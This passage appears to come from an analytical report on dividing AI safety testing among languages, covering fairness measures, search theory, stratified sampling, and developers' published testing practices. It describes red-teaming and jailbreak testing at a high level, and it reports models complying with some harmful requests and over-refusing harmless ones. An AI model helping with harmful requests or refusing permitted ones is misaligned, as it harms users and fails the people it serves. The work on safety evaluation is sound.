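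Large groups meet this condition easily if people need help independently of one another. When each person has a 1% chance of needing help, a group of about 92,000 is large enough for those values of ε and δ. Need is not independent in epidemics and coordinated attacks, because one case makes others more likely. The rule sets shares in proportion to average need, which matches shares by population only if need per person is the same in every group.

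### Harm averted or harm remaining?

Two measures of the harm a fairness rule adds can give very different figures for the same plan. Let H₀ be the harm with no intervention, H the harm left under the best plan, and E the extra harm that the fairness rule leaves. The price of fairness is E/(H₀ − H), the extra harm as a share of the harm that the best plan averts. The rise in remaining harm is E/H. The second figure equals the first multiplied by (H₀ − H)/H, so the ratio between them depends on what share of the original harm the best plan averts.

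| Share of harm that the best plan prevents | Price of fairness | Rise in remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 5% | 45% |
| 99% | 5% | 495% |

If the best plan prevents 90% of harm and the plan under the fairness rule prevents 85.5%, the fairness rule keeps 95% of the benefit but leaves 45% more harm. Supporters can truthfully cite the first figure and opponents the second. The Ebola study's 16% is a rise in remaining harm, like the second figure.

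The two measures can rank programmes in opposite orders. In the Rift Valley fever study, the price of proportional doses was lower in the larger vaccination programme (9% against 19%), but the rise in remaining infections was higher (16% against 3%). The larger programme prevented far more infections, so fewer remained and a given loss was a larger percentage of them.

Both baselines are valid. The price of fairness measures how much of the budget's benefit the rule undoes, while the rise in remaining harm measures how much the rule adds to the harm people still face. E is enough for choosing between two ways of dividing the same budget, and using it avoids having to estimate H₀. Once a system is in use with its safeguards, no one can directly observe the harm it would have done without them.

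### Sharing a larger model among four languages

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that save computing by letting a small language model answer first and passing some questions on to a larger one. The scarce resource is access to the larger model. The questions were in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu and came from three multiple-choice tests, which covered reading comprehension, academic knowledge and reasoning, and topic classification. The researchers paired a small and a larger model from each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, and ran each pair on each test, which made nine settings.

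The rule without fairness pools the four languages and forwards the questions where the small model is least confident. Confidence is the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices of answer. The fair rule ranks the questions within each language and forwards the same fraction from each, which is proportional allocation by usage.

When half of all questions went to the larger model, the rules with and without quotas did not differ significantly in accuracy in seven of the nine settings. In the other two, both with Qwen3 models, the rule without quotas was 0.69 percentage points more accurate on reading and 0.38 points less accurate on knowledge and reasoning. In every setting, the 95% confidence interval excludes a loss from quotas of more than 8% of the accuracy that routing added to the small model's own.

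The price of fairness cannot be negative when measured against the best possible division, so the setting where quotas did better shows that the rule without them was not the best possible. Hossen and colleagues measured how far off it was by calculating the score of a router given advance information about which questions only the larger model would get right. On the reading test, the small Qwen3 model alone answered 48.7% correctly. Sending half the questions to the larger model based on confidence raised this to 66.3%, and doing so with equal quotas raised it to 65.6%, but the perfect router would have reached 79.4%. Equal quotas therefore missed 45% of the best possible gain, and the rule without quotas missed 43%. On the knowledge test, confidence was hardly better than chance at finding the questions worth sending to the larger model.

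The quotas themselves may not have lowered the total at this budget. A perfect router has to pass on only the questions that the small model gets wrong and the larger one gets right. These made up about 31% of the reading questions for Qwen3, and the accuracies in each language suggest that they made up less than half in each of the four languages. If so, a quota of half the questions in each language would have had room for all of them.

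A tighter budget leaves less room for quotas. With only a quarter of the questions passed on, English probably had fewer correctable errors than its quota allowed for, while each of the other languages had more. This was also the only setting in which the rule without quotas did significantly better at both budgets, though by less than one point each time. The pattern resembles the Ebola model, where the best plan's shares moved closer to population shares as the budget grew.

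Equal quotas did not reliably narrow the gaps in accuracy between languages. These are averages over the nine settings:

| Language | Questions passed on, no quotas | Accuracy, no quotas | Accuracy, equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

The small models were usually more accurate in English, and without quotas they passed fewer English questions to the larger model. Equal shares mostly helped English, which was already served best, by giving it more access to the larger model and the other three languages less. The average gap between English and Urdu widened from 13.2 to 14.9 points. Accuracy in the worst-served language fell in five settings, stayed the same in three and rose slightly in one. These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and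 a wrong answer about a passage is a much milder failure than helping with a fraud.

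## What does proportional coverage cost when the resource is testing?

If a tester finds a way to get fraud advice out of a chatbot in Hindi and the developer fixes it, the fix protects every Hindi user. The fix is worth more when there are more Hindi users, but it costs the same. By contrast, a treatment bed or a turn with a larger model serves one person at a time, so a group twice the size needs twice as many.

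Testing also has two purposes, to find faults to fix and to measure how often a model fails. Proportional allocation makes testing less effective for both, by different amounts and for different reasons.

### How quickly testing finds faults

The mathematics of dividing up a search comes from the US Navy's hunt for German submarines in the Second World War. The mathematician Bernard Koopman described the methods in a confidential report in 1946 and later published a reworked version of the part on distributing effort (Koopman, 1957). Hohzaki (2016) restates the problem simply in *Search Games*. A target lies in one of n cells and is in cell i with probability pᵢ. If the target is in cell i, a searcher who spends effort φᵢ there finds it with probability 1 − e^(−φᵢ). The problem is how to divide a fixed total of effort among the cells.

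The exponential describes a random search. Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, derives it for an aircraft flying random tracks over a patch of sea. One unit of effort is enough track to cover the patch once without overlap, and B(z) is the chance of having found the target after z units. A small extra effort Δz helps only if the earlier tracks missed the target, so it raises the chance by (1 − B(z))Δz, which gives B(z) = 1 − e^(−z). After one unit, the aircraft has a 37% chance of having missed the target, whereas perfectly parallel tracks would have found it for certain. Braga adds that ordinary navigation errors made planned parallel tracks perform about as badly as random ones.

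Red-teaming resembles the random search. At first nearly every successful attack exposes a new fault, but later attacks increasingly hit faults that testers have already reported. A fixed list of test prompts is closer to the parallel tracks, since each prompt tests something new until the list runs out.

Software engineers have used the same law for ordinary programs. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Testing Resource Allocation, and Sensitivity Analysis in Software Development*, assume that each unit of testing effort finds faults in proportion to the number remaining. They calculate how best to divide 50,000 working hours among a program's ten modules. In their main example, the expected number of faults falls from 514 to 172. The paper reports this as a 33.6% reduction, but the number falls by about two-thirds, and 33.6% is roughly the share of faults left.

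For safety testing, let Hᵢ be the harm that faults in language i would do without any testing, and xᵢ the effort spent there. If each unit of effort removes a constant fraction of what remains, the harm left is

Hᵢ × e^(−xᵢ)

The table of rules for languages A, B and C also uses this law, with 1,000 hours of testing halving the failure rate, so one unit of effort there would be about 1,440 hours.

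The marginal return is also Hᵢ × e^(−xᵢ), the same as the harm that remains. The least-harm allocation makes marginal returns equal, so it leaves the same total harm, λ, in every language that gets any testing:

xᵢ = ln(Hᵢ/λ)

The developer chooses λ so that the efforts add up to the budget. A language that starts with less harm than λ gets no testing. Hohzaki gives the same solution for Koopman's problem, with pᵢ in place of Hᵢ.

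A developer can follow this rule by spending each hour in the language where the most harm remains, without solving any equations. Braga illustrates this with an aircraft that has two hours to search four equal patches of sea, where the chances of finding the target are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The aircraft searches the likeliest patch alone for 17 minutes, until that patch is no likelier than the next. It then divides its time between those two for 49 minutes, and among three for the rest. It never reaches the fourth patch, which would become worth searching after about 3 hours and 11 minutes.

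| Division of the two hours | Chance of finding the target |
|---|---|
| All in the likeliest patch | 34.6% |
| Equal | 39.4% |
| In proportion to the chance of each patch | 44.0% |
| Best | 45.5% |

The search would follow the same order whether it stopped early or ran longer. For a developer whose testing budget might change before release, this is a practical advantage over any rule that fixes shares in advance.

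### Three languages and six units of effort

In this illustrative example, 60 of every 100 users write in a large language, 30 in a medium-sized one and 10 in a small one. Without testing, the model would do 1 unit of harm per user in the large language, 2 in the medium-sized one and 6 in the small one, which comes to 60 units in each language and 180 in all. The developer has six units of effort, and a fix made in one language has no effect in the others.

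| Division of effort | Large, middle, small | Total harm left | Harm left per user, large language | Harm left per user, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (also the least-harm allocation) | 2, 2, 2 | 24.4 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| In proportion to users | 3.6, 1.8, 0.6 | 44.5 | 0.03 | 3.29 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 5.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 89.2 | 0.005 | 4.44 |

Proportional allocation leaves 83% more harm than the best division. Its price of fairness is 13%, meaning that it prevents 13% less harm than the best division does. But it leaves half as much harm as putting 90% of the effort into the large language. A developer that now tests that way would do much better with proportional shares, and better still with equal ones.

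Proportional allocation also makes users' outcomes less equal. With equal effort, a user of the small language faces six times as much harm as a user of the large one, the same ratio as before testing. With proportional effort, the ratio rises to about 120. Proportional allocation equalizes testing per user, but each user benefits from all the testing done in their language, which is 3.6 units for the large language and only 0.6 for the small one.

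Most of the extra harm in this example arises because harm per user differs between languages. If the harm were 1 unit per user in every language, the totals would be 60, 30 and 10. The best division would be 2.8, 2.1 and 1.0 units of effort, leaving 10.6 units of harm. Proportional allocation would leave 12.1, less than the 13.5 left by equal shares, and its price of fairness would be under 2%.

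Even here, proportional allocation gives the large language too much. The large language starts with six times as much harm as the small one, so the best division gives it ln 6, or about 1.8, more units of effort than the small one. As long as both languages get some testing, that difference stays the same as the budget grows, so the best shares move towards equality. In the Ebola model, the best shares moved towards population shares instead, because more money provided beds for more of the patients in each region.

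A larger testing budget can also make proportional allocation look better or worse, depending on the measure. These results are for the original example, with harm of 1, 2 and 6 per user:

| Units of effort | Harm left, best division | Harm left, proportional | Rise in remaining harm | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.2 | 78.8 | 19% | 11% |
| 6 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 83% | 13% |
| 12 | 3.3 | 19.8 | 499% | 9% |

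With 12 units, nearly all of the harm that proportional allocation leaves is in the small language.

A developer needs only rough estimates of the harm each language would suffer to use the least-harm allocation. If the developer overestimates the small language's harm by a factor of two and divides the testing effort on that basis, the total remaining harm is 25.6, only 5% above the minimum. If the estimate is ten times too high, the total is 36.7, still less than under proportional allocation. If it is ten times too low, the total is 45.2, slightly more than under proportional allocation. A developer who can estimate the harm to within a factor of two or three would therefore do well to use the estimates.

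### What could change the result

The exponential law is a convenient assumption, and nobody seems to have checked it for multilingual red-teaming. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, De Guenin (1961) considered it fairly realistic for many military searches but saw "definite drawbacks" to it in others, and extended Koopman's theory to other laws.

Some faults are probably much harder to find than others, so testers find the easy ones quickly and then progress slows more than the exponential law predicts. Suppose the rate at which testers find a fault varies among faults, following an exponential distribution with a mean of one. The harm left after x units of testing is then H/(1 + x). In the original example, equal shares are still best, leaving 60 units of harm, while proportional shares leave 72. That is 20% more harm, compared with 83% more under the exponential law, but the price of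 fairness falls only from 13% to 10%. If harm per user is the same everywhere, proportional shares leave within 1% of the least harm any division can achieve.

Testing may also be slower in some languages, for instance because testers have to wait for translations. If a unit of effort in the small language did half as much work as elsewhere, the best division would give that language slightly more, 2.3 units instead of 2. On a much smaller budget, it would give the language less, since the first hours would do more good elsewhere. With six units, proportional allocation would leave 56.0 units of harm, and the best division would leave 37.9.

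More importantly, a large language may take longer to search. Braga measures effort per square mile, because the same flight covers a smaller share of a large patch of sea than of a small one. Similarly, a language with more users may have more dialects, topics and ways of phrasing a dangerous request. Suppose this search area grows in proportion to the number of users, with the average area the same as before. Proportional allocation then searches every language equally thoroughly.

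| Division of effort | Harm left, same search area for each language | Harm left, search area in proportion to users |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24.4 | 26.3 |
| In proportion to users | 44.5 | 24.4 |
| Best | 24.4 | 19.9 |

Proportional allocation now beats equal shares. It still leaves 22% more harm than the best division, because harm per user differs, but its price of fairness is only 3%. If harm per user were also equal, it would be the best division. The more a language's faults depend on how varied its users are, rather than on the model and its training data, the weaker the case against proportional allocation. Faults probably depend on both, since a second million speakers will ask some new kinds of question but also many of the same questions as the first million.

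Huang and Lyu also assume that developers remove each fault as soon as testers find it, without introducing new ones. This assumption fits language models less well. The Microsoft red team found that a repair can take several rounds of testing and fixing, so the time developers have for repairs may limit progress. In that case, giving a language more tester hours would achieve little.

Attackers also make testing harder to divide, because someone looking for a fault to exploit can switch to the language that developers test least, even though the fault itself stays where it is. Hohzaki describes a similar problem in search theory, which moved on to games between a searcher and a target once submarines became fast enough to respond to a search.

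### Dividing tests to measure failure rates

An evaluation that measures a model's failure rate needs enough tests to keep chance errors small, but it doesn't have to find every fault. A developer whose model serves many languages can test a sample of conversations in each, then combine the results, weighted by each language's share of users. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and each language is a stratum.

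The best way to divide the tests depends on how variable the results are. For a test with only two results, harmful or not, the standard deviation S of a single result is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate. It is 0 if the model always or never fails and largest at a failure rate of 50%. Let Wᵢ be language i's share of the users and nᵢ its number of tests. The variance of the overall estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately the sum over the languages of

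Wᵢ² × Sᵢ² / nᵢ

The statistician Jerzy Neyman is known for the division that makes this as small as possible. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, describe it for evaluating AI models. Each group gets tests in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, Wᵢ × Sᵢ. Proportional allocation leaves out the standard deviation. With n tests in all, it raises the variance above the minimum by

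(1/n) × ΣWᵢ(Sᵢ − S̄)²

where S̄ is the average standard deviation, weighted by users. If every language has the same failure rate, the penalty is zero. It grows as the rates spread apart.

Take three languages with 60%, 30% and 10% of the users and failure rates of 1%, 2% and 10%. The overall failure rate is 2.2%. With 1,000 tests, the standard errors in percentage points are as follows:

| Division | Tests | Overall rate | Largest language | Smallest language |
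|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to users | 600, 300, 100 | 0.46 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Neyman allocation | 453, 319, 228 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Equal | 333 each | 0.43 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Proportional sampling estimates the overall rate with about 20% more variance than the best division of tests, and equal sampling with about 8% more. Proportional sampling would need about 1,200 tests to match the precision the best division achieves with 1,000. This is a modest increase, and a developer who wants only one overall number could reasonably accept it.

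The loss of precision is much greater for the smallest language. Its standard error under proportional sampling is 3.0 points, so a measured failure rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 16%. Equal sampling narrows this range to about 7% to 13%. Proportional sampling would need more than 3,300 total tests to measure the smallest language's failure rate that precisely. The problem gets worse with many languages. If a developer divided 1,000 tests among India's scheduled languages and English in proportion to speakers, Bodo would get one test.

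How precise an estimate of a group's failure rate needs to be depends on its use. A rough estimate is enough for dividing red-teaming effort, so even the 100 tests in the smallest language here would be a useful guide. But they would be too few to check whether the next version of the model had reduced the failure rate from 10% to 8%.

When tests differ in price, Morikawa and colleagues' rule is to divide the number of tests in proportion to Wᵢ × Sᵢ / √cᵢ, where cᵢ is the price of a test. If a test in one language costs four times as much as in another that is otherwise alike, the more expensive language should get half as many tests and twice as much money. It would get too few tests if spending were equal and too many if the number of tests were equal.

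In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices matter on a real set of 3,000 academic questions. They sorted the questions into five groups by difficulty and tried several ways of choosing which ones to check. The figures below are averages over five budgets, from 50 to 800 questions, shown as percentages of the result for a simple random sample.

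| Division among the groups | Squared error of the estimated score |
|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| In proportion to the square root of size | 86.3% |
| Approximate Neyman allocation | 83.7% |
| Neyman allocation with perfect knowledge | 82.8% |

Proportional allocation had about 10% more squared error than the ideal. The groups were levels of difficulty and the answers were right or wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how large the penalty would be across languages in a safety test. The approximate method needed no human judgements in advance. Instead, a smaller model answered each question ten times, and the researchers used how consistent its answers were to predict how variable the larger model's results would be.

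### When the failure rates are unknown

Neyman's rule depends on standard deviations that a developer can learn only by testing. The usual solution is to run a small pilot in each group and use the results to divide the remaining tests. But in a language with a 1% failure rate, a pilot of 100 tests has a 37% chance of finding no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and a developer following the rule would run no more tests in that language.

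Morikawa and colleagues show how serious such mistakes can be. They trained a program to classify online comments and tried to estimate its error rate from only 100 to 2,000 human labels. They divided the comments into five equal-sized groups by the program's confidence, so equal and proportional allocation would both give each group the same number of labels.

| Method | Mean squared error, compared with ideal Neyman allocation |
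|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 1.0 to 1.2 times |
| Pilot, then one division of the remaining labels | 1.3 to 15.7 times |
| Each label to the group that looks most useful so far | 1.8 to 33.6 times |
| TS-Neyman | 0.9 to 1.1 times |

With 2,000 labels, the method that always followed its latest estimates assigned 1,506 to the least confident group, where the ideal number was 703. That left too few to correct its early mistakes about the other groups. TS-Neyman, the researchers' own method, avoids this by randomly drawing a plausible standard deviation for each group before placing each label. A group with few labels has a wide range of plausible values, so it can still draw a high one and receive more labels.

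Noise from a small pilot can make an estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than an even split. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work by Cai and Rafi that reached the same conclusion. In the paper's simulations with continuous measurements, pilots of five observations per group were enough to avoid most of this loss of efficiency. Serious safety failures are harder to pilot, because nearly every result is "no harm" and five tests would usually find no failures.

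Equal allocation is therefore a sensible start when a developer knows almost nothing about the failure rates. Morikawa and colleagues warn that the division of tests that is best for an overall average can neglect small groups that matter for fairness or safety, and they recommend a minimum number of tests for each group.

### Finding a model's weak points

A developer deciding what to repair needs to know where a model is weak, and a precise overall score may not show this. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper by a team at Huawei, examined this problem with eight multilingual tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities. The team sorted the questions in each test into as many as 35 groups by capability, such as mathematics. They then used their method, DiagAnchor, to estimate how a model would do on the full test from its answers to a small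 fraction of the questions and the known answers of other models.

DiagAnchor first gives every group at least one question if the budget allows. It divides the rest with the formula that Blasi and colleagues use, calling the power β instead of τ, so that 0 again means equal weights and 1 means weights in proportion to size. With 5% of the questions, the results were:

| Measure | Equal weights | Weights in proportion to size |
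|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the estimated and true order of a model's capabilities | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Share of the three weakest capabilities found | 70% | 62% |
| Average error in the overall score, in percentage points | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Correlation between the estimated and true ranking of models | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Proportional weights gave more accurate overall scores and model rankings than equal weights, but a less accurate picture of each model's weak points. Every group had at least one question under both sets of weights, so leaving groups out did not cause the difference. With 10% of the questions, the correlation for capabilities fell even further, from 0.92 to 0.79, while the error in the overall score hardly changed. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons, but equal weights did better on both measures of weak points at every budget tried.

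As in the table of standard errors, proportional sampling estimates the average well but leaves small groups with noisy estimates, because it spends most of its tests on the large groups that dominate the average. Simple random sampling, which gives each group its proportional share on average, had the same problem. With 10% of the questions, it ranked the models nearly correctly, with a correlation of 0.94, but found only 41% of each model's three weakest capabilities.

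The study did not test safety, and its groups were capabilities, each pooling all languages. It measured how well the same samples revealed a model's weakest languages, but not how that changed with β. With 5% of the questions and without using other models' answers, random sampling found 47% of the three weakest languages, while random sampling balanced by capability found only 42%. A developer who balances tests by type of harm could likewise learn less about differences between languages.

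### Forecasting where rare failures will appear

Some of the most serious failures are too rare to measure directly under any of these divisions. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 3% chance of appearing in 333 tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting such failures from tests in which none has occurred.

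The researchers estimate how often each test prompt would produce the harmful behaviour over many attempts. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses may have a small chance of producing it. The highest of these chances rises in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts grows, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest values (after a transformation) and extend it to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

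The researchers also used the forecasts to divide a red-teaming budget. They could generate attack prompts with a cheap model or with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt, and wanted to know which would produce the single most effective attack for the money. Using the forecasts, they picked the right model in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing whichever model was more often the right choice would have succeeded in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

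A developer could try the same thing with languages, running a few hundred prompts in each and spending the next hours of testing on the language with the worst forecast. Nobody seems to have tested this. The experiment involved choosing between two sources of prompts to find one very effective attack, whereas the least-harm allocation depends on the total harm in each language. The forecasts also depend on later prompts resembling the test prompts. If few people have used the model in a language, a developer may have no realistic prompts to start from.

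## How is safety testing divided among languages and groups now?

No major AI developer appears to publish how much of its safety testing budget goes to each language. Outsiders have to infer the division from the tests companies report, shared testing programmes and research papers. Fixed sets of test prompts seem to cover a short list of languages fairly evenly and leave out the rest. Work that needs skilled people, such as red-teaming, seems to be mostly in English.

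### What developers report

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic upgraded to Fable 5.2 in November, the company tested the model's answers to harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It used the same languages to check whether the model refused harmless requests, known as over-refusal. The published results combine all seven languages, and Anthropic does not give the number of prompts in each.

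A combined figure can hide a large gap between languages. Without the extra instructions that Anthropic's chat service adds, the model helped with 5.3% of the harmful requests across seven languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, that could mean a failure rate of 5.3% in every language, or 3% in six and 19% in the seventh. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, recommends reporting results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, instead of as a single score.

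Anthropic also reports the model's results on two multilingual tests of ability: Global MMLU, which tests academic knowledge and is available in 42 languages, and MILU, which covers Indian languages. Cost may explain part of the difference in coverage, because a computer can mark multiple-choice answers in any language, while judging whether a free-form answer is harmful takes a human reader or a reliable automated grader.

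The card gives less detail about language for tests that need more human work. For longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A new test of influence operations has 16 such scenarios, with ten conversations for each. Anthropic doesn't name the languages used in these tests. It publishes some figures on outside testers' effort but doesn't break them down by language. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get past the cybersecurity safeguards, and 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts.

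OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) without naming languages. OpenAI bases many of the harmful-request tests on real conversations that its earlier models handled badly. A language with few users supplies few such conversations, and OpenAI can use only the failures it notices. Unless the company corrects for this, these tests are probably divided by usage to some extent, without anyone having chosen proportional allocation.

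The safety results listed in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for a model released in February 2026, come from automated evaluations, not human evaluation or red-teaming. Automation makes it cheaper to add languages, but the grading may be worse in some of them. In the joint exercise by AI safety institutes, automated graders and human experts disagreed most in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

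*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports much wider coverage, with safety tests in 50 languages. DeepSeek translated its whole test set into the most widely used languages and only a sample of it into the others, which is an explicit rule for dividing tests that favours larger languages. The tests contain about 9,300 questions in all, an average of under 190 per language. With a true failure rate of 10%, that many questions would give a standard error of about two percentage points, which is enough to find a badly protected language but not to rank similar ones.

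### Research and public test sets

Safety research outside the companies also focuses mostly on English. Lemofouet and colleagues report that Yong and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found a persistent and growing gap between English and other languages.

In an August 2026 review of 50 papers, selected from about 1,500, Lemofouet and colleagues found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for other multilingual regions, even though their search terms included Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic. They excluded papers that dealt only with English, so the review cannot show English's share of safety testing and is more useful for comparing the other languages.

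Two collections differ widely in how many prompts they have per language. SEALSBench, which Lemofouet and colleagues describe, focuses on Southeast Asia and has 266,000 prompts in nine languages, an average of nearly 30,000 per language. The Amplify Initiative collected 8,091 prompts in seven languages, including Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, an average of fewer than 1,200 per language. The gap in effort is probably smaller than the gap in prompts, because SEALSBench includes translated prompts, which take less work to produce, while the Amplify Initiative's prompts came from 155 subject experts.

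In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) show how much work a careful test takes. They wrote 228 harmful prompts in English and adapted another 172 from existing collections to refer to Nigerian institutions, politics, ethnic groups and locally available materials. They then translated all 400 into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and ran them on six models.

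Two native speakers per language judged whether each answer was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether the model had understood the request. The last question matters because a model that fails to understand a harmful request can look safe. Testing only three languages, with one message per conversation, produced 7,200 answers and required 14,400 human readings. Anyanwu and colleagues add that qualified testers are particularly scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and that the standard red-teaming collections are entirely in English.

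Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Tests of whether a model helps with advanced cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are even more concentrated in English. A shortage of experts who speak other languages is one obstacle, and security is another. The test questions can contain dangerous details, which any translator, translation service or grading platform could leak. Export-control laws may also restrict who can read the questions. These problems arise with each added language, however few people speak it.

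### Shared testing programmes

Several organisations have tried to fill the gaps together. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the joint exercise in ten languages, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The choice of languages seems to depend partly on which governments took part. It includes Kiswahili, a national language of Kenya, but not Spanish, Hindi, Arabic or Portuguese, which all have more speakers.

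Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also held a red-teaming challenge, in which over 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to make language models produce stereotypes in regional languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that participants succeeded more than 1,000 times. They brought local knowledge that translated prompts lack, but the challenge covered only bias, not fraud, weapons or self-harm.

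MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It covers 12 areas of harm in English, French and Chinese, and MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts for each supported language. Developers can practise on some of them, while MLCommons keeps the official test set private. The consortium's jailbreak test is much smaller, with 264 starting prompts divided equally among 11 types of harm.

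| Programme | Languages | Prompts per language |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons AILuminate | 3 | More than 24,000 |
| Amplify Initiative | 7 | About 1,160 on average |
| AI safety institutes' joint exercise | 10 | About 700 |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | 3 | 400 |
| DeepSeek's R1 tests | 50 | Under 190 on average |

A prompt that a Nigerian researcher wrote and two native speakers graded took far more work than one that a computer translated and graded. The counts are therefore a better guide to which languages get some attention than to how much effort each one gets.

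### How far this is from proportional shares

MLCommons gives English, Mandarin and French about 24,000 prompts each. Ethnologue, a reference work on the world's languages, lists about 1.5 billion speakers of English, 1.2 billion of Mandarin and 310 million of French, including second-language speakers. If MLCommons divided the same 72,000 prompts in proportion to speakers, English would get about 36,000, Mandarin 29,000 and French 7,000. By this rough comparison, French has more than three times its proportional share. Hindi and Spanish, with over half a billion speakers each, have no prompts so far.

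Anthropic's list has a similar cut-off. Its seven languages have about 4.3 billion speakers, with people who speak two of them counted twice, so at least 3.5 billion people speak none of them. The list includes Korean, with about 80 million speakers, but leaves out Spanish, Bengali, Portuguese and Indonesian, which each have around 250 million or more.

Bengali has more speakers than Korean, but Korean may well be used more with Claude. Developers publish little about the languages their users write in, though figures by country are more common. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic attributed a little over a fifth of all use of its chat service to the United States and about 7% to India. Its reports also list Japan among the countries that use Claude most, though Japanese is not one of the seven languages in the safety test. These figures are hard to convert into shares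 by language because many people in India, for example, write to chatbots in English.

The tilt towards English may depend on the type of testing. If Anthropic divides its prompts equally among seven languages, English gets 14% of them, which is less than the United States' share of users alone. Allocating those prompts in proportion to users would therefore move effort towards English. For red-teaming, where English seems to get nearly everything, proportional allocation would probably move effort away from English. A developer's overall tilt depends on how much it spends on each type of testing, so the split of 90%, 5% and 5% in the earlier worked example is an assumption, not an estimate of what any company does.

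### Testing by demographic group

Companies publish even less about how they divide testing among groups defined by something other than language, though age is a partial exception. OpenAI has separate tests for users under 18 in six categories: sexual content, self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, gore, and age-restricted goods or dangerous activities. It runs these tests on difficult examples from real use, with its protections for teenagers switched on. OpenAI says the results should not be read as estimates of how often failures happen in ordinary conversations.

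For other groups, a common test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which covers age, race, gender, disability, socioeconomic status and other attributes. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version adds that the younger person could not remember some names, to test whether the model gives the correct answer when that answer contradicts a stereotype.

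Anthropic reports 100% accuracy on the ambiguous questions and 89.9% on the others, but doesn't break these scores down by attribute. Even a breakdown wouldn't show whether a model treats older or disabled users worse, because the benchmark tests only what the model assumes about people in a story. Its questions are also in English and based on stereotypes common in the United States. Singapore's challenge and Anyanwu and colleagues' prompts about Nigerian ethnic groups cover prejudices that the benchmark misses.

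### The Facebook precedent

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed thousands of internal documents that give a rare view of how a technology company divided safety spending. Frenkel and Alba (2021) reported in the *New York Times* that 87% of the company's global budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States. North America as a whole had only about 10% of the daily users.

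By these figures, Facebook spent about 60 times as much per user in the United States as elsewhere. Dividing the budget in proportion to users would have raised the rest of the world's share from 13% to about 90%. A Facebook spokesman told the *New York Times* that the figures were incomplete because they left out the company's outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. The true gap was therefore probably smaller.

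Facebook also ranked countries by priority, as Newton (2021) described in *The tier list*. For work on elections, the company put Brazil, India and the United States in the top tier and monitored them continuously from "war rooms". Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy came next, followed by a tier of 22 countries. In all other countries, the company generally acted only if moderators passed a problem on to it.

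India's case shows that a high risk ranking does not guarantee matching resources. India was in the top tier for elections and was Facebook's largest market, yet it shared 13% of the misinformation budget with every other country outside the United States. Facebook had trained its automated moderation systems in only five of India's 22 official languages. The ranking and the budget covered different kinds of work, so they do not contradict each other.

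Unlike developers fixing a model, moderators have to judge each post separately. The precedent is therefore more useful as evidence about disclosure, since the public learned of the division only through a leak.

### What laws and commitments require

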